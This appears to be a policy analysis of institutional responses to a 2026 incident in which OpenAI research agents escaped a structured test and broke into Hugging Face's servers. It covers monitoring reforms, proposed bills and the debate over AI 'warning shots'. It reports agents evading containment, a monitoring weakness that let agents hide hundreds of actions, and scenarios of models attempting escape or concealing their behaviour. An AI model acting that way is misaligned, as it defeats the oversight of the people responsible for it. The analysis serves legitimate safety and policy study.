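The more important change is in what OpenAI monitors. Before July it concentrated on the training and internal uses it considered most dangerous, and did not monitor every test in which a model could use tools. It now requires monitoring of all such tests, and of reinforcement learning with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the breach. After the most serious kind of alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

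This remedy suits the cause. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. Before 9/11, American intelligence agencies had similarly failed to combine what they knew. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers.

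OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. No federal law requires the company to keep paying this, and its competitors may choose not to. After a few years without a serious incident, cutting the monitoring would be an obvious way to save money.

Outside evaluators could make such neglect easier to notice. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing independent evaluators inside the companies that train the most capable models. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, had already tried something similar in a pilot review at OpenAI earlier in the year. In October they reported several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes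 frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it uses in practice, but the two groups have not verified this.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the accord as a single page of voluntary commitments, an approach Trump called "self-policing". The companies promised to monitor their models for dangers such as hacking, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and to bring in outside auditors.

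The AI accord's first deadlines have not arrived. On 3 December, US officials and the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) met and agreed on dates. By 31 December, each company should have an internal team and an external auditor, and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards, and it "will aim to have" an independent committee of its board review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord has no penalties, so a company that misses a date risks only embarrassment.

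The administration was already using voluntary methods before the breach. On 2 June, Trump signed an order directing agencies to create a framework under which developers could let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other partners. The order ruled out compulsory licensing. By early September, the White House had described the framework to a few companies but had not published it, and one non-profit had sued to obtain it.

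### Investigations

On 10 September Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened an investigation into OpenAI through a subcommittee he leads, and Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies information about its models' risks. Both cited the Hugging Face attack, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Hawley sent 16 questions and asked for answers by 1 October.

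The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has more power to compel answers. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wants documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. According to press reports, the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so the incidents may have widened it rather than caused it. Eight state attorneys general have also sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, and Australia's parliament has taken up the Medicare case.

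The *Columbia* board's job was to find out why the accident happened and publish the answer. None of these investigations has that job. OpenAI and METR have done part of it in their own reports, but OpenAI chose what to show its investigators. Consumer protection lawyers will mostly ask whether the companies misled their customers.

### The Kill Switch Act and its gap

Two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the breach, a Democrat and a Republican in the House, Ted Lieu of California and Nathaniel Moran of Texas, jointly proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, describes the bill as a direct response. It would require the largest developers to keep the technical means to slow down or stop their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use those means if a system threatened catastrophic harm.

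According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would cover only systems that cost more than $100 million to train. A company that offers such a system to others would be covered only if it had earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Developers would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

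As written, the bill would probably not have applied to the breach that prompted it. It counts only incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses), and only systems that a company offers to others. The Hugging Face breach began inside a structured test. Lieu could argue that the incident was no longer part of the test once the agents reached another company's servers, but the bill would still not cover the model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI was not selling it and never intended to release it.

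Exempting tests from reporting makes sense because developers run them to provoke dangerous behaviour. If developers had to report every bad result to the government, officials would get more reports than they could handle, and companies might test less. Congress could keep the exemption for behaviour that stays inside a test and remove it when the behaviour affects an outsider's systems.

Even without the gap, an emergency order would have done little in July. OpenAI was able to stop its agents and did so once it knew what they were doing, but it didn't know for more than a week. The reporting duty and the monitoring that OpenAI has since added address that problem better than an off switch does.

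### The other bills

The FRONTIER Act fits the July breach better because it also covers models that a company only uses internally. It would require developers to report incidents and submit to independent audits. The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) dates the bill to June, but the House numbers bills in order and this one has a later number than the Kill Switch Act, so the firm probably meant an earlier draft. Either way, its sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, had started work on it before the breach.

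Obernolte and Trahan now disagree about how far the bill should override state law. As introduced, it would stop states from adding their own requirements in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Trahan's revision would override only weaker state laws. It would also add audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

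On 10 November, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would make the government's voluntary reviews compulsory. Before releasing a powerful model, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to it for 30 days, extendable by another 30. They would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk. A review before release would not have covered OpenAI's research model either, because OpenAI was not releasing it.

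Anthropic has sent members of Congress its own draft bill, based on a framework it published in June. It would require safety tests, incident reports and regular reviews by outside evaluators. The government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of causing more than $1 billion of damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. None of this year's incidents came close to causing that much harm, though the test concerns what a model might do in the future. The bill would also override some state laws, which would benefit Anthropic because it operates in every state.

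Members of Congress have made other attempts to regulate AI. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) relays a report that senators from both parties were negotiating a safety bill in September. Their main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the race between companies could end in human extinction, rather than the breach. The same month, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed banning "superintelligence" and pausing advanced AI development until a regulator exists. *AI kill switch bill is dead* (Mark, 2026), a post on an investment blog, reports that the Republican senator Rand Paul blocked a colleague's attempt to pass a kill switch bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any single senator can stop.

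By early December Congress had passed none of these bills. The Kill Switch Act was still in committee, though Lieu wanted a vote before the session ends on 3 January. On 1 December the House sent Trump a bill that speeds up permits for energy projects, which critics say will help the AI industry build data centres faster, according to Common Dreams' *'Death Sentence for Our Planet'* (2026). Congress may also restrict chip exports to China through the defence bill, which has the advantage of passing every year. The push for these restrictions comes from a scandal involving the chip maker Nvidia and has little to do with rogue agents.

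### Laws that were already coming

California has gone further than Congress. On 9 September Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law requiring a state agency to designate, by 1 January 2028, independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and another setting up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. The breach may have made them easier to sign, but legislators had already introduced both bills in early 2025. Neither contains a kill switch. Newsom vetoed a bill with one in 2024, and the breach did not revive the idea in California.

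Illinois's governor signed the state's law on AI audits on 6 July, several days before the agents reached Hugging Face, so the breach did not prompt it. The European Union gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose AI models in August, but it had passed the law granting that power in 2024.

| Response | How binding | Under way before the breach? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
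| OpenAI's training pauses | Company's choice | No | Over by 1 October |
| OpenAI's wider monitoring | Company's choice | Partly, on riskier work | In use, by OpenAI's account |
| White House accord | Voluntary | No, but a voluntary scheme was | First deadline 31 December |
| FTC investigation | Legal demand for documents | Reportedly yes | Open |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | No, but the idea dates from 2024 or earlier | In a House committee |
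| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Yes, a June draft | Sponsors disagree on a revision |
| American AI Security Act | Bill | Unclear | In two House committees |
| Anthropic's draft | Private draft | Yes, a June framework | Shared with members of Congress |
| California's two laws | Law | Yes, bills from 2025 | Signed, duties start in 2028–29 |
| Illinois's audit law | Law | Yes, signed 6 July | Signed |
| EU enforcement powers | Law | Yes, legislated in 2024 | In force since August |

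The more binding a response is, the more likely it was to be under way before the breach, mostly because legislatures rarely write and pass a new law in five months. The breach may still have influenced these laws, but counting every AI law from the second half of 2026 as a result of the incidents would greatly exaggerate their effect.

### The midterm elections

On 3 November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 House seats for the Democrats, against 173 for the Republicans, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. AI was a prominent issue. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that in an NBC exit poll 23 percent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor. Other accounts of the same poll say the question covered "AI and data centers". *How AI Backlash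 Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that well-funded pro-AI groups struggled to turn their money into victories.

These figures are weak evidence that voters were reacting to the incidents. The economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy worried voters more, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that data centres were not the top issue. People mostly object to data centres because of where they are. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes a survey of 1,000 adults in August, a few weeks after the breach, in which 65 percent opposed a data centre in their community. Asked why, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life, 10 percent their utility bills and only 13 percent a general distrust of AI and the industry. Voters approved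 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting data centres, but limiting construction in Ohio does not prevent an agent from escaping a test.

The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, says that 81 percent of voters in its own poll wanted candidates who support AI safety. Respondents give up almost nothing by agreeing with that, and the group has an interest in the result.

The election has nevertheless changed the bills' prospects. Lieu becomes the fourth-ranking Democrat in the House in January, which should help the Kill Switch Act if it has to start again. The main obstacle is Trump, who said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost. Giella thinks he may have to reconsider on AI because it is one of the few subjects with support in both parties (*What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, 2026). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of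 each chamber. If everyone voted, the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

Congress is also arguing over who should handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming speaker, has not ruled out a special House panel, but some incoming committee leaders are reportedly lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions. Committee leaders also had jurisdictions to protect when Congress ignored the 9/11 Commission's advice on oversight. More than two dozen members of both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of future incidents quickly and advise Congress on them. As an informal group, the caucus can't issue subpoenas or send bills to the floor.

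## Would a larger AI incident bring lasting reform?

The AI incidents of 2026 did little damage, and by early December Congress had passed no law in response. A worse incident, such as a cyberattack that cut off a region's water for a week, would get far more attention. But attention is only the first step in Birkland's chain from event to learning, and writers on AI "warning shots" disagree about how far along that chain a worse incident would lead. Nearly all of these writers were already worried about AI, and many want governments to act now, which gives them a reason to doubt that waiting for an incident would work.

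### The hopeful case

After a visible failure, advocates can ask governments to respond to something that has happened instead of acting on a prediction. According to *Preparing for a Warning Shot*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, pauses and mandatory oversight may become politically discussable only after such a failure. The essay cites Dario Amodei, who said that much stronger rules would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger".

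The essay gives reasons to think such a failure might come before a catastrophe, though early writing on AI risk often assumed that none would. Developers replace their models often, so a model that expected to be replaced might make a clumsy attempt to break free before it could succeed. Models are also very good at some tasks and poor at others, so one could overestimate itself and fail in public. But a model that trusted its successors to share its aims could wait.

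Only a few companies train the most capable models, so a regulator could station staff in each of them, which nobody could do with thousands of banks. But a few rich companies can easily organise against rules, as the big banks did. Models that anyone can download are a further problem, because their developers can't enforce safeguards on other people's computers.

Many draft laws are ready, which matters because policy windows close quickly. Besides the bills on kill switches and audits, Crowell & Moring list two that would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking. They also list a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell that would require developers to report any loss of control over an agent. States could act first, and Lau and colleagues note that Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November.

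*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) has a more detailed plan, modelled on rules in other security-critical industries. Companies would decide in advance what counts as an incident and notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering one. The agency would contain the incident and strengthen defences against future ones. The plan would have made little difference in July, because the 24 hours would have started only once OpenAI noticed the breach.

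*Warning Shots* (2026), a post in the newsletter The Real AI, is more optimistic and argues that disasters such as Chernobyl and 9/11 are the wrong comparison. It says politicians could delay responding to those disasters because their own lives weren't clearly at risk, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill them too. It compares AI to nuclear weapons instead, whose power governments grasped before the first detonation. But governments responded mainly by building the weapons. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete disarmament, then built tens of thousands of warheads. The argument also depends on politicians believing that AI could kill them, and that is still in dispute.

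### The doubtful case

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an immediate halt to the development of more powerful AI. His *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Students who were alone reacted 75 percent of the time, but five of eight groups of three did nothing. Students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10 percent of the time. In Yudkowsky's view, people were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but when it sounds, everyone knows at once that they can leave without embarrassment. He argued that no sign of approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at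 almost any intellectual task, would work like that, because people could always argue about what it meant.

Yudkowsky was writing about signs that powerful AI is near, and an accident can come closer to a fire alarm than those signs do. OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so nobody had to argue about whether it had happened. But some people see the breach as an early form of a much worse danger, and others see it as a badly isolated test.

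In 2024 Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research questioned whether catching an AI trying to escape would persuade its developer to slow down or stop using it. OpenAI's response to the incidents of 2026 is partial evidence on this question. It paused some of its training, but only until it thought it had fixed the weaknesses.

Some AI safety researchers took the response to COVID-19 in early 2020 as a preview of how governments would handle AI. If AI improves gradually, institutions should have time to learn from experience, act on early signs and agree that there is a problem. Governments had the same opportunities in the pandemic, and many countries still wasted February 2020. Other researchers replied that governments would have years to deal with AI instead of about two months, and could prevent dangerous systems from being built. Evidence from SARS makes the comparison a little less gloomy,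 since governments of countries with SARS deaths reacted more sharply to rising COVID-19 cases. No government has had an equivalent experience with AI.

### Would the rules arrive too late?

Congress passed the Homeland Security Act 14 months after the attacks of 2001, and the Dodd-Frank Act 22 months after Lehman Brothers failed. AI could change a great deal in that time. Researchers often measure progress by the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, based on how long a skilled person would take. Several estimates from 2026, including those of the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, suggest that this length doubles about every four months. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of about 11 in 14 months and 45 in 22 months.

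If the best AI system at the time of an incident can complete a task that takes a person 16 hours, the best system could complete one that takes a person about a month of full-time work by the time a law as quick as the Homeland Security Act passed. With a law as slow as Dodd-Frank, that would rise to about four months of work. These estimates depend heavily on how long it takes for the length of tasks AI can complete to double.

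| Doubling time | Growth in 14 months | Growth in 22 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 25-fold | 161-fold |
| 4 months | 11-fold | 45-fold |
| 7 months | 4-fold | 9-fold |

This doesn't mean a law would be 11 or 45 times out of date. The estimates come mostly from software tasks with checkable answers, and they count a task as within reach when the system succeeds half the time, or 80 percent in some versions. They don't measure how much harm a system could do. A duty to report incidents or admit auditors works much the same regardless of how long a task the system can complete.

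Fixed numbers and named tests become outdated much faster. The AI Kill Switch Act's $100 million threshold for training costs could miss dangerous models if training becomes cheaper. A regulator would learn little about a model that can work for a month by testing whether it can carry out a two-day hacking task. Congress could let an agency update such details, but later regulators could use that freedom to loosen the rules, as they did with Dodd-Frank.

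Laws also take time to put into practice after they pass. If the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every four months, it would grow about 15-fold between the signing of California's law on risk assessors and the January 2028 deadline for designating them.

Governments can act faster. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act in seven weeks, and the length of tasks AI systems can complete would grow by only about a third in that time. But Congress did not study the attacks first. A country that takes a year to understand an incident will write better rules, but the systems they cover may no longer be the most dangerous. A draft law prepared in advance shortens the delay only if it fits the next incident, and the Kill Switch Act would not fully cover even the last one.

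### Other differences from earlier disasters

After an AI disaster, people may not agree that AI was involved, whereas everyone knew within hours that hijackers had caused the attacks of 2001. In *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* (2025), Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, imagines an AI system killing several thousand intensive-care patients to minimise costs and suffering. She expects that hospitals would first blame power cuts or a faulty update, and that many people would have lost interest by the time investigators found the cause. She thinks an incident helps only to the extent that campaigners have already prepared the public to understand it.

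A pandemic that someone started with an AI model's help would be even harder to trace. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a 2026 essay that supports a halt to frontier development, notes that scientists still disagree about the origins of COVID-19 and the 1918 influenza. The company behind the model could search its records, but it might not have kept them or might want to hide them. A careful attacker would also split the work among several accounts and models.

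Companies can use this uncertainty to delay regulation. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn that calls for "evidence-based policy" were used this way in the debates over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. They want the first AI rules to focus on producing evidence. Mandatory incident reports would do that, and legislators who disagree about the size of the danger could still support them.

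Even when AI is clearly responsible, engineers may not know why it behaved as it did. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AI failures with the 1967 fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft, so they could trace the fire to a probable cause, damaged wiring near a leaky cooling line. Six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the Moon succeeded. AI developers, by contrast, usually retrain a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare, without learning what caused it.

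The comparison is fair for the models but less so for the companies around them. After the July breach, OpenAI identified and fixed gaps in its isolation and monitoring. An institution can learn to contain models it doesn't understand, at least while containment works.

Some harm may never become visible. *An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, says that people are likely to lose control of AI gradually. A model might first withhold information, then mislead people, and later act against their intentions, while seeming normal most of the time. The paper proposes five levels of severity, with levels three and four separated by whether people could still reverse what has happened. By level four, the model may be hiding what it does, so the most serious cases would be the least likely to become focusing events.

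Rivalry could also stop frightened companies or governments from slowing down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two players racing to deploy AGI, where the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe would hurt both equally. In a simplified version with invented numbers, winning is worth 100, losing is worth 0, and whoever deploys first has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe worth −5,000 to each player.

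- Deploying first is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 5,000 = −410.
- Waiting while the rival deploys is worth −0.1 × 5,000 = −500.

Both outcomes are terrible, but deploying first is better by 90. Raising the harm from the catastrophe to 50,000 wouldn't change that gap, because the player suffers the harm either way. Tan therefore expects that smaller disasters won't slow the race, since they don't change the prize for winning. Making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the harm, or agreeing in advance to share the winner's gains, could change the players' calculation.

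The conclusion depends on the assumption that one player's restraint doesn't reduce the danger. If waiting cut the chance of a catastrophe to 5 percent, because the rival then felt able to take more care, waiting would be worth −250 and be the better choice. An incident that convinced rivals that restraint reduces the danger could matter a great deal. OpenAI's pauses also don't fit the strict model, though they were too short for it to lose much of its position.

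AI is also very profitable, and after an incident its makers can offer more of it as the remedy. They could argue for more AI in drug development after a pandemic, or in defence after a cyberattack. In 2025, after someone used its model Claude to carry out cyberattacks, Anthropic argued that the same abilities "make it crucial for cyber defense". Anthropic may well be right, but the argument makes it harder to turn public anger into limits on AI, an obstacle that reformers did not face after hijackings or the SARS outbreak.

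Finally, people may get used to small incidents. In 2015 a cyberattack cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours but made little lasting impression outside the security profession. A cruder attack on the Colonial Pipeline in the United States in 2021 led to fuel shortages, panic buying and White House involvement. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* concludes that disruption to daily life makes more of an impression than technical sophistication. By that standard the Hugging Face breach was a weak warning. More disclosures followed it, and by October another breach was hardly a surprise.

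Frequent incidents can also keep an institution in practice, as bank failures do for the FDIC, and this is part of the hopeful case. Whether AI incidents would do the same probably depends on whether anyone has to respond. Repetition would build skill if a law required an investigation of every serious incident, but without any such requirement people would more likely stop paying attention.

### The disasters that nobody survives

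SARS, the 2001 attacks, the financial crisis and COVID-19 all left governments that could hold inquiries, pass laws and keep records. Researchers can study what societies learned from these disasters only because the societies survived them. If an earlier disaster had killed everyone, nobody would be alive to study it, so anyone who looks back will find that humanity has always survived, whether the dangers were small or people were lucky. This survivorship bias is weaker for local disasters, because outsiders can write about a city that never recovered, but it is complete for a disaster that kills everyone.

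History can therefore help show how often surviving societies reform, but not whether the next shock will be survivable. Suppose, as an invented example, that each serious AI incident had a 5 percent chance of being unsurvivable. If institutions learned nothing, the chance that at least one of ten would be unsurvivable is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. If they learned perfectly from the first one they survived, the chance would be 5 percent. Learning would remove most of the danger, but only precautions taken before the first incident could reduce the remaining 5 percent.

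Yudkowsky and Soares think that a system able to defeat humanity would not make a clumsy attempt first, so a survivable disaster would almost always come from a much weaker system. Governments could then easily draw the wrong lesson from it. After an AI-assisted biological attack, for example, companies might argue that they must hurry to build a better AI for defending against pandemics. Yudkowsky and Soares also note that COVID-19 did not lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, though they concede that the United States seemed inclined by 2025 to stop paying for it. The uneven abilities of current models weaken their argument, since a system could be good enough to attempt something disastrous and still fail, but neither view can be tested safely.

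### Signs to watch

The essay *What Convincing Warning Shot Could Help Prevent Extinction* calls a warning shot convincing only if more than half of policymakers then want to stop AI development. That standard is very demanding, and useful reforms could pass even if it isn't met. Other signs will be easier to observe.

| What to watch | Favours the hopeful case | Favours the doubtful case |
|---|---|---|
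| The next serious incident | Outside investigators publish its cause within months | People still dispute AI's role a year later |
| Federal law | A reporting duty that covers internal models and tests that harm outsiders | No law, or one with the Kill Switch Act's gaps |
| White House accord | Companies meet the December and January dates, and auditors publish findings | Companies miss the dates and nothing happens |
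| OpenAI's monitoring | Still running in 2028, with competitors doing the same | OpenAI cuts it to save computing costs |
| Safety limits | Companies keep to them when a new model crosses one | Companies loosen them to allow a release |
| Public attention | Each incident leads to hearings or new evidence | Worse incidents get less coverage than the July breach |
| Rivalry | Competitors slow down together or accept liability | A company that pauses loses ground and doesn't pause again |

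One reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested asking AI researchers in advance what would alarm them. Pollsters could ask legislators the same question before the next incident and follow up afterwards. People who had named their own threshold would find it harder to explain the incident away.
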